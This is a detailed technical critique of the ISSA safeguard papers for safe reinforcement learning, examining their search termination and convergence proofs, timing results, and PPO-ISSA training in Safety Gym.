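The ISSA papers include separate claims about search termination and finite-time convergence. Search termination means that, at a given time step, the safeguard finds a safe action after finitely many queries. This doesn't by itself guarantee finite-time convergence, which means that an unsafe robot returns to the safe states in finite time.

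If the safe action set is nonempty, ISSA finds a safe action on the boundary of that set in a finite number of iterations (Proposition 2).

### How the proof works

Phase 1 always ends, because the steps in each direction double in length and soon reach a safe action or leave the motors' limits. But it may end without a candidate, so the proof depends on phase 2, which looks for an anchor on a grid and then searches the line between the anchor and the reference action. Zhao and colleagues divide this part of the proof into three lemmas.

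Lemma 3 shows that if a box with equal sides fits inside the safe action set, a fine enough grid must have a point in the box. With one control, the box is an interval. If it is 1 long and the grid points are 0.9 apart, the interval cannot fit between two neighboring points. With more controls, the same argument applies to each separately, and the grid contains every combination of values. The size of the box is unknown, but the safeguard keeps refining the grid, so the spacing eventually becomes small enough.

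Lemma 4 shows that bisection returns an action within ε of an edge, because the bracket always contains an edge.

Lemma 5 shows that one of the two searches along the line must succeed. If the reference action is at 0 and the anchor is at 1, both searches test the action at 3/4. If the search from the reference action finds nothing safe, the action at 3/4 is unsafe, so the search from the anchor can bisect when it gets there. The action at 3/4 is within the motors' limits because it lies between two actions that are.

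The argument works only if the first step is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or a further halving. With a first step of s, the search from the reference action tests s, 3s, 7s and so on, and the argument needs one of these to equal 1 − s, the first point that the search from the anchor tests. With a first step of 0.3, one search would test 0.3 and 0.9 and the other 0.7 and 0.1, and both searches could fail.

The journal paper claims an upper bound on the number of iterations, but its proof only shows that the number is finite. A bound for phase 1 is easy to work out. Suppose two controls each run from −10 to 10, with β = 1 for every direction and ε = 0.1. No two actions are more than 28.3 apart, so a search can test points at distances 1, 3, 7 and 15 before it leaves the limits. The last gap, from 7 to 15, is 8 wide, and seven halvings reduce it to 0.0625, which is below ε. Each direction therefore takes at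 most 11 queries, and ten directions take at most 110.

With twelve controls of the same range, Phase 1 needs at most 15 queries per direction. This maximum increases only slightly as the number of controls grows.

### When the safe actions have no width

Lemma 3 assumes that a nonempty safe action set contains a box. The papers do not justify this assumption, and it can fail when k is the smallest value the design rule permits.

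When the earlier example robot, with n = 1 and k = 0.5, drives straight at an obstacle at top speed, its only safe acceleration is full braking at 2 m/s², but any turning rate is safe. On a plot of acceleration against turning rate, the safe combinations form a line segment, which cannot contain a square of any size.

In this state, whether phase 2 ends depends on how the programmer lays out the grid. If the grid includes the motors' limits, the search tests full braking right away. If the grid is made of the midpoints of equal cells, the search gets closer to full braking with each refinement but never tests it, so it would go on forever.

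This example assumes vanishingly short time steps, as the continuous-time design rule does. With steps of 0.02 s, the segment widens into a thin strip because braking also shortens the distance the robot covers during the step. Any braking above about 1.96 m/s² is then safe. If the robot's drive command runs from −10 to 10 in proportion to acceleration, the strip is 0.2 wide.

A slightly larger k repairs the proof. With k = 0.55, any braking between 1.82 and 2 m/s² is safe at top speed. The same range is safe whenever the robot is approaching a single fixed obstacle, as long as it doesn't turn toward the obstacle. If it is moving away, it can hold its speed or accelerate, again as long as it doesn't turn toward the obstacle. Every state then has a rectangle of safe combinations of acceleration and turning, with a fixed minimum size. There is also a box of safe motor commands if small changes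 in the commands cause only small changes in motion.

With this slack, the index reaches zero only slightly farther from the obstacle in a head-on approach at top speed, at 0.74 m instead of 0.69 m. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest k that keeps the safe action set nonempty optimal, but a designer who wants the search to end reliably should choose a slightly larger k.

The journal paper contains a condition that resembles the missing one. Zhao and colleagues write that their method finds a safe action as long as the safe set is "regular", meaning that it equals its interior plus that interior's boundary. In the preprint, they required only that the safe set not be "a collection of singleton points", and allowed it to consist of separate pieces.

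Neither condition guarantees Lemma 3, because the safe set contains states, while the lemma requires a box of actions. In the example, the safe set is all states in which the robot is at least 0.15 m from the obstacle. This set is regular, but the safe action set in one of its states is a line segment. Lemma 3 would hold if the safe action set had to be regular, since a nonempty regular set has an interior, which always contains a small box. The safe action set could still be in separate pieces, because a grid search can find a box in any of them.

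Regularity would still not limit how long the search takes. Box size could vary between states with no lower limit, in which case the grid search would end at every step but could take arbitrarily long. The slack in k is more useful to an engineer because it gives the box a minimum size.

### How many points the grid needs

The proof of Lemma 3 includes a bound on the number of grid queries. The bound is a product with one factor per control. The factor for control i is ζᵢ, the width of the safe action set along that control, divided by the grid spacing and rounded up.

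This bound is far too low. Suppose two controls run from −10 to 10 and the safe action set is a box with sides of 1. This size is realistic, since the braking range from 1.82 to 2 m/s² in the example corresponds to 0.9 on such a control. With a grid spacing of 0.99, the formula gives 2 × 2, so the search would need fewer than four queries. That would be enough if the grid covered only the safe action set, but nobody knows where that set is before the search.

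The grid has to cover the whole action space, so ζᵢ should be the full range of the control. That takes 21 points per control, so the grid has 21² = 441 points for two controls and 21¹², about 7 × 10¹⁵, for twelve.

Even these figures hold only if the safeguard starts with the right spacing. If it starts with the points −10, 0 and 10 and halves the spacing each time, it may have to go down to 0.625, because 1.25 is too wide to guarantee a hit. It would then test up to 33 points for one control and 1,089 for two, provided that it doesn't test any point twice.

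Zhao and colleagues attribute the long computing time of phase 2 to "random sampling", although their algorithm specifies a grid. The difference affects the guarantee, because no number of random draws makes success certain. A random action lands in the example's box with a probability of 1 in 400, so it takes about 1,840 draws to find the box with 99% probability.

### Measured search times

A grid is slow but feasible for wheeled robots with two controls. ISSA is practical for a robot with many controls only if phase 1 almost always succeeds. Zhao and colleagues measured how often phase 1 succeeds on two Safety Gym robots. Point has one control for driving and one for turning, and Doggo, the four-legged robot, has twelve controls. They ran 200 searches on a task with one hazard, a circular area the robot must not enter. In the table, m is the number of directions, success means phase 1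 found at least one safe action, and candidates are the safe actions found per search. The searches did not run in parallel.

| m | Point: time | Success | Candidates | Doggo: time | Success | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.023 s | 96.2% | 1.2 | 0.068 s | 80.2% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.038 s | 100% | 2.3 | 0.116 s | 90.3% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.076 s | 100% | 4.6 | 0.228 s | 92.5% | 5.1 |
| 20 | 0.160 s | 100% | 9.8 | 0.461 s | 98.1% | 10.7 |
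| 40 | 0.302 s | 100% | 18.1 | 0.910 s | 99.0% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 0.737 s | 100% | 25.7 | 2.190 s | 100% | 33.9 |

In their other experiments, the authors used ten directions for Point and 20 for Doggo. Time grows in proportion to the number of directions, m, at about 7.6 ms per direction for Point and 23 ms for Doggo. The authors attribute the difference to the simulator, which takes longer to compute a step for the four-legged robot.

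They conclude that more controls do not necessarily make the search take exponentially more computation, and this holds for Doggo. With 20 directions, about half lead to a safe action. We would expect this if the safe actions lie on one side of a nearby boundary, because half of all directions point toward that side however many controls there are. A scene with several hazards close together could leave a much smaller set of safe actions, and the table doesn't cover that case.

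In the Doggo experiment, all 20 directions failed in 1.9% of searches. If each direction had a 53% chance of success in every state, this would almost never happen, so there must be particular states in which very few directions lead to a safe action. At this failure rate, a robot that needs ten corrections per second would enter phase 2 about every five seconds.

Random directions cannot explain how good the results are for Point with three directions. An average of 1.19 candidates means that each direction succeeds about 40% of the time. If the directions were independent, all three would fail in at least 22% of searches, but they failed in only 3.8%. The program may have spaced the directions evenly, since three directions 120 degrees apart cannot all point away from a straight edge. With three random directions, as the printed algorithm specifies, phase 2 should run much more often than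 in the table.

The table also gives little information about how long phase 2 takes. With three directions, phase 1 failed in about a fifth of Doggo's searches, yet the average time per direction was about the same as with 100 directions, when phase 1 never failed. Either the times leave out phase 2, or phase 2 found a safe action within its first few queries, because searching a whole grid with even two values for each of the twelve controls would mean checking 4,096 points.

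The limit of 11 queries per direction for Point gives a rough estimate of the search time. Each direction takes 7.6 ms, so a query takes at least 0.7 ms and a grid of 441 points takes at least 0.3 s. The same calculation for Doggo gives at least 1.5 ms per query and more than 300,000 years for the full grid. These figures assume the values of β and ε used above, because the papers do not report the values used in the experiments. For a robot like Doggo, Proposition 2 guarantees that the search ends, but not that it ends soon enough to be useful.

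### Trading time for reward

Using fewer directions saves time but reduces reward. Zhao and colleagues measured both for Point on the task with four hazards, averaging over 100 searches and five random seeds. The table gives time and reward relative to those with ten directions.

| m | Simulation time | Total search time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.297 | 0.301 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.504 | 0.511 | 0.826 |
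| 10 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Going from ten directions to five saves about half the time, and going down to three saves another fifth of the original time.

The simulator accounts for more than 98% of the search time in every row, so optimizing the rest of the code would hardly help. A simulator ten times as fast would cut Point's search from 76 ms to about 9 ms. The authors suggest replacing the physics simulator with a faster approximate model, though this would introduce prediction errors.

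### Whether the search is fast enough for a real robot

By default, Safety Gym's Point robot receives a new action every 0.02 s, after ten physics steps of 0.002 s each. Point's usual search takes nearly four times as long, and even a search with three directions takes slightly longer than 0.02 s. Doggo's usual search takes 0.461 s, which is 23 times as long as 0.02 s. The search was therefore too slow for real-time control at this rate in every tested setting. The papers don't name the computer that ran the tests, and a faster one might change the result for Point.

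The low-level motor controller's response time of six milliseconds does not include the search for the action.

A slow search during training makes training longer but does not reduce safety, because simulated time pauses while the safeguard makes its queries. Each training iteration used 30,000 time steps. If one step in ten needed a correction, the searches would add about four minutes per iteration for Point and 23 minutes for Doggo. The papers do not report how often the safeguard had to search.

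A physical robot keeps moving during the search. At 1 m/s, it covers 7.6 cm during a typical Point search and 46 cm during a typical Doggo search, so the safeguard finds an action for a state the robot has already left. The safeguard could predict where the robot will be when the search ends and start the search from that state, but the robot still needs a safe action in the meantime.

For a wheeled robot among fixed obstacles, braking can fill this role and also replace the grid. With n = 1, braking in a straight line at a rate of v/k keeps the index from rising. The safeguard could test this action with one query and use it as the anchor. Bisecting between it and the reference action takes at most nine more queries with the ranges and tolerance above, so phase 2 would need about ten queries instead of hundreds. The papers do not propose this shortcut. The programmer would have to know which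 command produces the desired braking, but the design rule already requires some knowledge of the brakes. The shortcut would be harder to use on Doggo, where no single control works as a brake.

### What parallel computing can and cannot do

The paper's main proposal for shortening a search over many directions is parallel computing, with one direction per processor. Ten copies of the simulator could probably bring Point's search below 0.02 s, because a single direction takes 7.6 ms on average and the search would last only as long as the slowest direction. Doggo's search would still take more than 0.02 s with 20 copies, because each direction takes 23 ms on average.

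To test a harder case, Zhao and colleagues built a toy problem in which only half the range of each control is safe. The safe share of the action space is 1/2 with one control, 1/4 with two and 1/4,096 with twelve. They increased the number of directions exponentially and found that the parallel version took nearly the same time throughout. They think this suggests the search could work in real time for robots with many controls.

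The result shows that extra directions add little time while there are enough processors to handle them, but the search still needs just as many directions. Suppose the reference action lies just outside the corner of the safe region where all twelve controls meet their safety limits. A random direction leads into the region only if all twelve of its components have the right sign, which happens once in 4,096 draws on average. Doggo's usual 20 directions would then succeed in about 0.5% of searches, and a 95% chance of success would take about 12,000 directions. Each processor would also need its own copy of the physics simulator, set to the robot's current state at the start of every search.

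## Keeping the robot safe when time steps are not tiny

If every state has a safe action and the search finds one at every step, the robot's whole path should be safe. Theorem 1 of the ISSA papers proves this as forward invariance, meaning that a robot that starts with φ₀ ≤ 0 and φ ≤ 0 keeps both at or below zero. The theorem relies on the continuous-time design rule and assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at a time and that the time between actions is close to zero. Real controllers have longer time steps, so the journal paper adds a second theorem for them.

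### From safe steps to a safe path

The proof begins with the index φ. When φ is zero or negative, an action qualifies only if φ is also zero or negative at the next step, and the same holds at every later step.

A robot inside the forbidden zone can have a negative index if it is backing away quickly. Zhao and colleagues therefore have to show separately that a robot outside the zone cannot enter it while its index stays at or below zero. A robot farther than d_min from the obstacle cannot reach the zone in a vanishingly short step. If the robot is exactly at d_min, the distance terms in the index cancel and φ ≤ 0 becomes σ − k·ḋ ≤ 0, so the distance must be growing at a rate of at least σ/k. For the earlier example robot, with σ = 0.04 and k = 0.5, that rate is 0.08 m/s.

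This argument relies on the tiny time step to rule out jumps in the distance. The proof that a safe action always exists relies on it too, because it counts every action as safe while the index is negative. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the example robot moves 2 cm in a 0.02 s step, and its index can go from slightly negative to clearly positive before the controller reacts.

### Testing an action over the wrong length of time

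Suppose the example robot is driving straight at an obstacle at top speed, 0.691 m from the obstacle's center. The robot's index is −0.001, and the policy proposes to keep the same speed. If the safeguard queries the simulator for only 0.00001 s, the index barely changes and the safeguard accepts the action. But the robot carries out the action for 0.02 s, which raises the index to 0.019. A query for the full 0.02 s would have shown this increase.

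Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a toy robot whose state consists of its position and heading. Its two controls set speed and turning rate directly. There is one fixed, circular obstacle, and the index is

φ = (r + R)² − p²,

where r and R are the radii of the robot and the obstacle, and p is the distance from the obstacle's center to the line along which the robot is heading. A negative index therefore means that the robot would miss the obstacle if it drove straight on. The reference policy drives forward at constant speed and ignores the obstacle.

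The simulation runs for 100 steps of 0.01 s, starting from an unsafe state. When the safeguard also tests actions over 0.01 s, the index falls steadily to below zero. When it tests them over 0.00001 s, the index jumps to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. Only the length of the query differs between the two runs, so the mismatch between query length and simulation step must cause the jump. The test uses a single scene and a different index from the one in the design rule, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in Safety Gym.

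Matching the two time steps is easy with a simulator, and the Safety Gym safeguard already does it by simulating each candidate action for one full step. But matching them doesn't ensure that a safe action exists, so longer steps also need a new design rule.

### When convergence became part of the guarantee

The continuous-time rule also leaves out robots that start in an unsafe state. The 2021 proof covers only forward invariance, although Zhao and colleagues also claim convergence in the abstract on the proceedings website.

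In the journal paper, Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to setting η = 0, which never requires a positive index to fall. They write that a robot starting from an unsafe state is then "unable to converge" to the safe set. That claim is too strong, because the robot is still free to choose actions that lower the index, and it did return to safety in the 2021 experiments.

### A design rule for longer time steps

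The discrete-time rule keeps the formula for φ but fixes n at 1, which makes the errors from longer steps easier to analyze. It adds a positive constant η₀ and sets two conditions:

- σ must be greater than the largest distance by which the robot can approach an obstacle in one step.
- (η₀/dt + v_max)/k ≤ min{−a_min, a_max}, where dt is the length of a time step.

The required decrease η is no longer a constant. At each step the safeguard sets it to

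η = η₀·|cos α|,

where α is again the angle between the robot's heading and the line to the obstacle.

Multiplying both sides of the inequality by k turns it into a comparison of rates. Braking lowers the index at k times the deceleration, and this rate must exceed the sum of η₀/dt and v_max. Here η₀/dt is the rate at which the index has to fall when the robot is heading straight at the obstacle, and v_max is the rate at which the shrinking distance raises the index at top speed.

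The example robot can speed up or brake at 2 m/s². With k = 1 and dt = 0.02 s, σ must be above 0.02, so 0.04 is large enough. The inequality becomes η₀/0.02 + 1 ≤ 2, which allows η₀ up to 0.02. The table shows how this limit changes with k. The last column gives the number of steps the index takes to fall from 0.1 to zero if it drops by exactly η₀ each step.

| k | Largest η₀ | Distance where φ = 0, head-on at 1 m/s | Steps from φ = 0.1 |
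|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 m | no guarantee |
| 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.74 m | 50 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.94 m | 10 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.19 m | 5 |

At k = 0.5, the smallest value that satisfies the continuous-time rule, the robot needs all its braking just to keep the index from rising. Convergence requires a larger k, which makes the robot start slowing down farther from obstacles.

In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues omit the division by k from the inequality, although their proof includes it. The two versions are the same at k = 1, but at k = 0.5 the preprint's version would allow η₀ = 0.02, which the example robot's brakes cannot achieve.

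### Why a safe action exists under this rule

The proof expands the next value of the index in powers of the time step:

φ(next) = φ + dt·φ̇ + dt²·φ̈/2 + error.

The continuous-time proof needed only the first two terms. Here Zhao and colleagues keep the third and show that the error is at most

(a_m + v_max·w_m)·(1 + k·w_m)·dt²·(e^(|w|·dt) − 1),

where a_m and w_m are the largest acceleration and turning rate in either direction. If the example robot can turn at 4 rad/s, the limit of Safety Gym's Point robot, the bound is about 0.001 at full turning rate. It shrinks to zero as w does.

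The proof therefore looks for a safe action with w close to zero, so that the angle to the obstacle hardly changes. What remains is a condition on acceleration alone:

−a·cos α ≥ (η/dt + dt·a·cos α/2 + v·cos α)/k.

If the robot is approaching the obstacle, it brakes fully. Because η contains |cos α|, every term is proportional to cos α. This factor cancels, and the design rule guarantees that the remaining condition holds. If the robot is moving away, it speeds up, which is why the rule also includes a_max.

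For the example robot with k = 1, full braking at top speed lowers the index by 0.0204 in one step. The rule requires 0.02, so the margin is only 0.0004.

### How a robot can circle without becoming safe

The factor |cos α| makes the proof work, but it creates a new problem. When an obstacle is directly to the robot's side, cos α is zero, so speeding up or braking has no immediate effect on the distance. The rule requires no decrease in this position because acceleration could not produce one.

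A robot could comply with this rule forever without reaching φ ≤ 0. Suppose the example robot circles an obstacle at 0.5 m/s, 0.17 m from its center. The distance never changes, so the index stays at 0.19 − 0.17 = 0.02. The required decrease is zero at every step, so the robot complies. In Safety Gym, hazards are areas on the floor that a robot can drive through, so it could also circle inside one and violate the user's limit at every step.

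The convergence trigger, CTrigger, is meant to break this pattern. It runs after ISSA has picked an action, and steps in only if φ is positive and |cos α| is below a threshold. It then replaces ISSA's action with another safe action, chosen according to the robot's speed:

- Below half of top speed, it looks for an action with at least half the acceleration that the robot can produce in both directions. The robot speeds up if it is moving away from the obstacle and brakes if it is getting closer.
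- At half of top speed or above, it looks for an action with a turning rate of at least half of a constant called w_trigger.

The robot must be moving before it turns because turning affects the index through the product of speed and turning rate. Turning on the spot changes its heading but not the index.

The threshold is the smaller of √3/2 and Δ_min/2, where Δ_min is the smallest change in cos α that such a turn produces in one step. If |cos α| is below Δ_min/2 and cos α then changes by at least Δ_min, |cos α| ends up above Δ_min/2. The rule then requires the index to fall by at least η₀·Δ_min/2. The policy may steer the robot back to the side-on position afterward, but CTrigger will push it out again, and the index falls a little each time.

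Zhao and colleagues chose the factor of one half in these conditions by experience. Requiring a stronger turn or acceleration would get the robot out of the side-on position sooner, but fewer actions would qualify, so the search might take longer. CTrigger finds its actions by uniform sampling and relies on the same lemma as ISSA's grid search, so it has the same difficulty with robots that have many controls.

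### A turn that may not be safe

The constant w_trigger has two meanings in the journal paper. In the algorithm, it describes how fast the robot can turn at high speed. To estimate it, Zhao and colleagues try different control inputs at speeds above half the maximum, record the highest turning rate at each speed, and take the lowest of these rates.

In the proof, w_trigger is a turning rate small enough to be safe. Lemma 9 covers robots moving at half of top speed or faster with |sin α| ≥ 1/2. It shows that turning away from the obstacle lowers the index in proportion to the turning rate, and that for a slow enough turn this outweighs the approximation errors. Some positive range of turning rates is therefore safe, but the lemma doesn't give its width.

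The proof does not connect how fast the robot can turn to how fast it can turn safely. If a robot can turn at 4 rad/s but only turns up to 1 rad/s are safe in some state, CTrigger would search for a safe turn of at least 2 rad/s and never find one. A programmer can avoid this by measuring turning rates among safe actions only.

Measuring Δ_min has a similar problem. The measured value is the smallest change recorded in simulated turns from various angles. A finite sample can miss the worst case, so this value may be too high, and a turn might still leave |cos α| below the threshold.

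### Theorem 2 and the extra margin

By Theorem 2, ISSA with CTrigger guarantees forward invariance of the set of states with φ₀ ≤ 0 and φ ≤ 0, and finite-time convergence to it. The argument that the safety index φ stays at or below zero is the same as before. Convergence follows because φ decreases repeatedly until it reaches zero.

When the safety index φ reaches zero, the robot may still be inside the forbidden zone, on its way out. While φ ≤ 0, the distance must grow at a rate of at least σ/k there, so the robot leaves in finite time. If the example robot with k = 1 is 5 cm inside the zone at that moment, it needs at most about 0.8 s to get out.

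The proof still has to show that a safe robot cannot enter the zone during a step. It uses a margin σ*, which for n = 1 can be any number below σ that exceeds the farthest the robot can move toward the zone in one step. For the example robot, σ* could be 0.03. If the robot is within 3 cm of the zone, φ ≤ 0 means it must be moving away. If it is farther out, it cannot reach the zone in one step, because it moves at most 2 cm.

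This argument is more cautious than necessary. With k = 1, a robot 5 cm from the zone can have φ ≤ 0 only if it is approaching at 0.01 m/s or less. Even if it speeds up, it gets only about a millimeter closer in one step, so it cannot move the worst-case 2 cm.

For practical use, Zhao and colleagues suggest subtracting σ* from the limit on the next index:

φ(next) ≤ max{φ − η, 0} − σ*.

This creates a buffer for a robot that is already well inside the safe states, but it can make recovery impossible. If the example robot is approaching head-on at top speed with φ = 0.1, it would have to lower its index by 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 in one step. Full braking would lower it by only 0.0204, so no action would qualify. Raising σ by 0.03 instead creates the same buffer without requiring a larger decrease at each step.

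### How long the return to safety can take

The proof includes an upper limit on the number of steps before φ reaches zero:

φ(x₀)/(η₀·c) × (v_max/min{−a_min, a_max} + 1).

Here x₀ is the starting state, and c, the threshold on |cos α|, is the smaller of √3/2 and Δ_min/2. The fraction in front is the number of times the index has to fall by the minimum amount. The bracket is meant to be the number of steps between one such fall and the next.

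The units in the bracket don't match. Speed divided by acceleration is a time in seconds, and the formula adds one step to it. The term comes from CTrigger's low-speed case, in which a robot that starts from rest and uses half its acceleration needs v_max/min{−a_min, a_max} seconds to reach half of top speed. Dividing by dt turns this into a number of steps:

φ(x₀)/(η₀·c) × (v_max/(dt·min{−a_min, a_max}) + 1).

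The papers don't include a worked calculation, but the example robot shows how much the correction matters. If k = 1, η₀ = 0.02, the starting index is 0.1 and the assumed threshold is c = 0.05, the fraction is 0.1/0.001 = 100.

| Version | Steps between falls | Total steps | Time at 0.02 s per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.5 + 1 | 150 | 3 s |
| With division by dt | 25 + 1 | 2,600 | 52 s |

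A threshold of 0.05 is high for this robot. If w_trigger is 4 rad/s, CTrigger may pick a turn of only 2 rad/s, which changes α by 0.04 radians in one step. At the worst angle, this changes cos α by about 0.02, so c is about 0.01. The corrected limit is then 13,000 steps, or more than four minutes.

If a slow robot is still getting closer to the obstacle, CTrigger makes it brake, but even the corrected formula leaves out the time it takes to stop. Stopping and then reaching half of top speed in reverse can take twice as long as reaching that speed from rest.

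Most robots should recover well within these limits. The calculation assumes that the robot keeps returning to the least favorable angle and that the index falls by the minimum amount each time. In a head-on approach, the example robot needs at most five steps to bring its index from 0.1 to zero. Turning can also help much more than the proof assumes. At top speed with an obstacle to its side, the robot lowers its index by about 0.08 in one step by turning away at 4 rad/s.

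The limit gets worse as time steps get shorter. Halving dt halves the largest possible η₀, roughly halves Δ_min and doubles the number of steps needed to gain speed, so the limit rises to about eight times as many steps, or four times as many seconds. It grows without bound as dt approaches zero.

This affects Zhao and colleagues' claim, in the journal paper's abstract, that ISSA also guarantees convergence in continuous time. Theorem 1 covers only forward invariance, and shrinking the time step in Theorem 2 does not give a finite convergence time. Convergence in continuous time may well hold for such robots, but these proofs do not establish it.

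### The test from unsafe starts

To check convergence in Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues ran 20 trials in which they started two agents from the same unsafe state and followed them for 100 time steps. One agent used the learning algorithm PPO alone, and the other used it with ISSA and CTrigger. The agent with ISSA and CTrigger reached the user's safe set in every trial. The cost of the PPO-only agent fluctuated without settling at zero.

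One hundred steps take two seconds at Safety Gym's default rate. This is shorter than both limits in the table, but those are worst-case limits for an example robot, so we cannot tell from the test which version of the formula is right.

The test also provides little evidence that CTrigger helps. In their 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues had already reported a return to safety within 100 steps in 20 trials of PPO-ISSA without CTrigger. Both papers list η = 0 for the PPO-ISSA runs, which does not guarantee convergence. The journal paper's table of index parameters omits η₀ and σ, so readers cannot tell whether the runs with CTrigger satisfied the discrete-time rule.

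A robot can leave a hazard fairly easily. The larger hazards have a radius of 0.15 m, so a robot driving straight at 0.5 m/s leaves one within 0.6 s, or 30 steps, wherever it starts. Staying out is harder, and the unprotected agent failed to do so. A direct test of CTrigger would start the robot on a circular path around an obstacle and compare results with and without the trigger.

### The assumptions that carry the result

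Theorem 2 replaces the vanishing time step with an upper limit on dt:

a_min/2 + v_max/(4·dt) > (a_m + v_max·w_m)·(−a_min/v_max + w_m)·dt.

Lemma 9 uses this condition to show that the benefit of a slow turn outweighs its harm. For the example robot with w_m = 4 rad/s, the condition allows time steps of up to about 0.07 s. But w is the rate at which the angle to the obstacle changes, so it also includes the robot's motion past the obstacle. At 1 m/s and a distance of 0.15 m, this motion can add 6.7 rad/s, which lowers the limit to about 0.036 s. Safety Gym's time step of 0.02 s satisfies the condition in both cases.

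The theorem also assumes that acceleration and turning rate stay constant during each step. In the simulations, the motor controller takes up to 6 ms to respond, which is nearly a third of a 20 ms step. A query that also simulates the motor controller includes this delay, so the safeguard can still check each action correctly, but the proof that a safe action exists does not account for the delay.

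Less obviously, the robot must also be able to drive backward. Suppose the example robot is standing still, facing an obstacle 0.17 m away. Its index is 0.02, and with η₀ = 0.02 the rule requires the index to reach zero in the next step. Driving forward raises the index and turning on the spot leaves it unchanged, so only reversing can lower it. The proof covers this case by assuming the robot can brake at full strength at any speed, even from rest. But the paper's assumptions restrict v to values between 0 and v_max, and don't include the ability to reverse. Under the continuous-time rule, with η = 0, the robot could have stayed where it was.

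Like the proof for the continuous-time rule, this proof assumes that the simulator is accurate and doesn't cover a parked robot that a person approaches from the side.

The strictest condition limits the number of nearby obstacles. With longer steps, an obstacle whose index is slightly negative can become critical before the next action. Zhao and colleagues therefore allow only one obstacle at a time to have an index above −Δφ_max, where Δφ_max is the largest possible change in the index during one step. For the example robot with k = 1 and a turning rate of up to 4 rad/s, Δφ_max is about 0.1. If the robot is driving at top speed toward two obstacles that are both almost straight ahead, only one of them may be within 1.29 m. Under the continuous-time rule with k = 0.5, the distance was 0.69 m.

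Convergence is harder to guarantee than invariance in crowded scenes. Among fixed obstacles, braking can keep every index from rising, but convergence requires the highest index to fall. Suppose the example robot is parked midway between two obstacles whose centers are 0.34 m apart, facing one of them. It is outside both forbidden zones, but both indices are 0.02. Driving forward raises one index, reversing raises the other, and turning on the spot changes neither. The robot could escape by turning 90 degrees and driving out, but the discrete-time rule does not allow the turn because it does not lower the index right away.

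## Training an agent with the safeguard in Safety Gym

The proofs cover safety, but not how well an agent can learn while a safeguard keeps replacing its actions. Zhao and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym by adding ISSA to an agent trained with the PPO algorithm. The combination, PPO-ISSA, had no safety violations in any of the eight task variants. Its reward ranged from 73% to 108% of PPO's reward without a safeguard.

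### The tasks and the obstacles

Most of the runs use the Point robot, which has two controls, one for acceleration (up to 2.5 m/s²) and one for turning rate (up to 4 rad/s). The policy reads an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a magnetometer, a velocimeter and a simulated lidar with 16 readings for each kind of object. It does not receive a map.

In the Goal task, the robot has to drive to a marked area. It earns one point for every meter it gets closer and another point when it arrives, and then a new goal appears at a random place. A detour doesn't directly reduce the score, because the robot regains any points it loses by moving away. But it takes time, so the robot reaches fewer goals per episode. In the Push task, the robot has to push a box to the goal, and it earns points for bringing both itself and the box closer.

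The obstacles are either circular hazards, which the robot can drive through, or solid pillars. In a hazard, the cost at each step is the robot's depth inside the circle, in meters. Touching a pillar adds a cost of 1 per step.

The hazard cost depends heavily on the hazard's size. At 0.5 m/s and with steps of 0.02 s, a robot that drives through the middle of a hazard with a radius of 0.15 m collects a total cost of about 2.25. For a radius of 0.05 m, the total is only 0.25, because the robot spends less time inside and never gets as deep.

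Each variant, or suite, is named for its task, the kind and number of obstacles, and d_min in meters. Goal-Hazard4-0.15, for example, is the Goal task with four hazards and a d_min of 0.15. The researchers trained each agent five times on every suite, with different random seeds.

### The other agents

The comparison includes four agents without ISSA:

- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and limits how much a single update can change the policy. It ignores costs.
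- PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, and raises that multiple as long as the average cost is above the limit.
- CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) estimates how each update would affect the expected cost and looks for an update that keeps it within the limit.
- PPO-SL combines PPO with the learned linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. This is the strictest setting, but it constrains only the expected cost, which the algorithms must estimate from experience. With a limit of zero, the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian can never decrease, because costs are never negative. The other settings are Safety Gym's hand-tuned defaults, and all the agents use neural networks of the same size.

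### What the agent learns from a replaced action

In PPO-ISSA, the robot carries out the action that the safeguard passes on, and PPO receives a reward and new sensor readings. After 30,000 steps, PPO updates the policy using its record of those steps.

Recording the reference action, rather than the replacement the robot carried out, avoids distorting PPO's update. PPO compares how likely the new and old policies are to choose the recorded action, and the old policy did not choose the replacement. The agent then learns as if the safeguard were part of the world, much as it learns about friction.

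This has a drawback, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing. Many unsafe actions share the same closest safe action, so they lead to the same reward and the same next state. In the earlier example, where an action is safe if 2u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, the closest safe action to both (1, 1) and (2.2, 1.6) is (0.2, 0.6). The agent therefore gets no sign that (1, 1) was the better proposal, even though (2.2, 1.6) is much farther from the safe set.

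Alternatively, the safeguard can be the last layer of the policy, but this requires the derivative of the safe action with respect to the reference action, which ISSA's search does not provide. This limitation may matter little, because Markgraf and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, aliasing did more harm when the safeguard was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. Their theory does not cover PPO, and it assumes that the safe actions form a convex set and that the safeguard always finds the one closest to the reference action.

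ISSA does not meet that last condition. It searches in random directions, so the same reference action in the same state can lead to different replacements. This makes a deterministic simulator look noisy to the agent. Searching more directions makes the replacements more consistent and closer to the reference action, which may partly explain why reward rose with the number of directions.

A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the size of the correction. At 0.1 per unit of distance, the penalty would be 0.09 for proposing (1, 1) and 0.22 for proposing (2.2, 1.6), so the agent could distinguish the two actions. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including experiments with real quadrotors, in which such a penalty often worked better than a constant one or none.

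In principle, the penalty doesn't change which behavior is best, because an agent that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. But PPO adds random variation to its actions, so an agent working close to the edge of the safe action set would occasionally incur the penalty and might learn to avoid the edge. The reward formulas in the ISSA journal paper contain no such penalty, so its effect on PPO-ISSA is unknown.

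### Does a safeguard limit what the agent can achieve?

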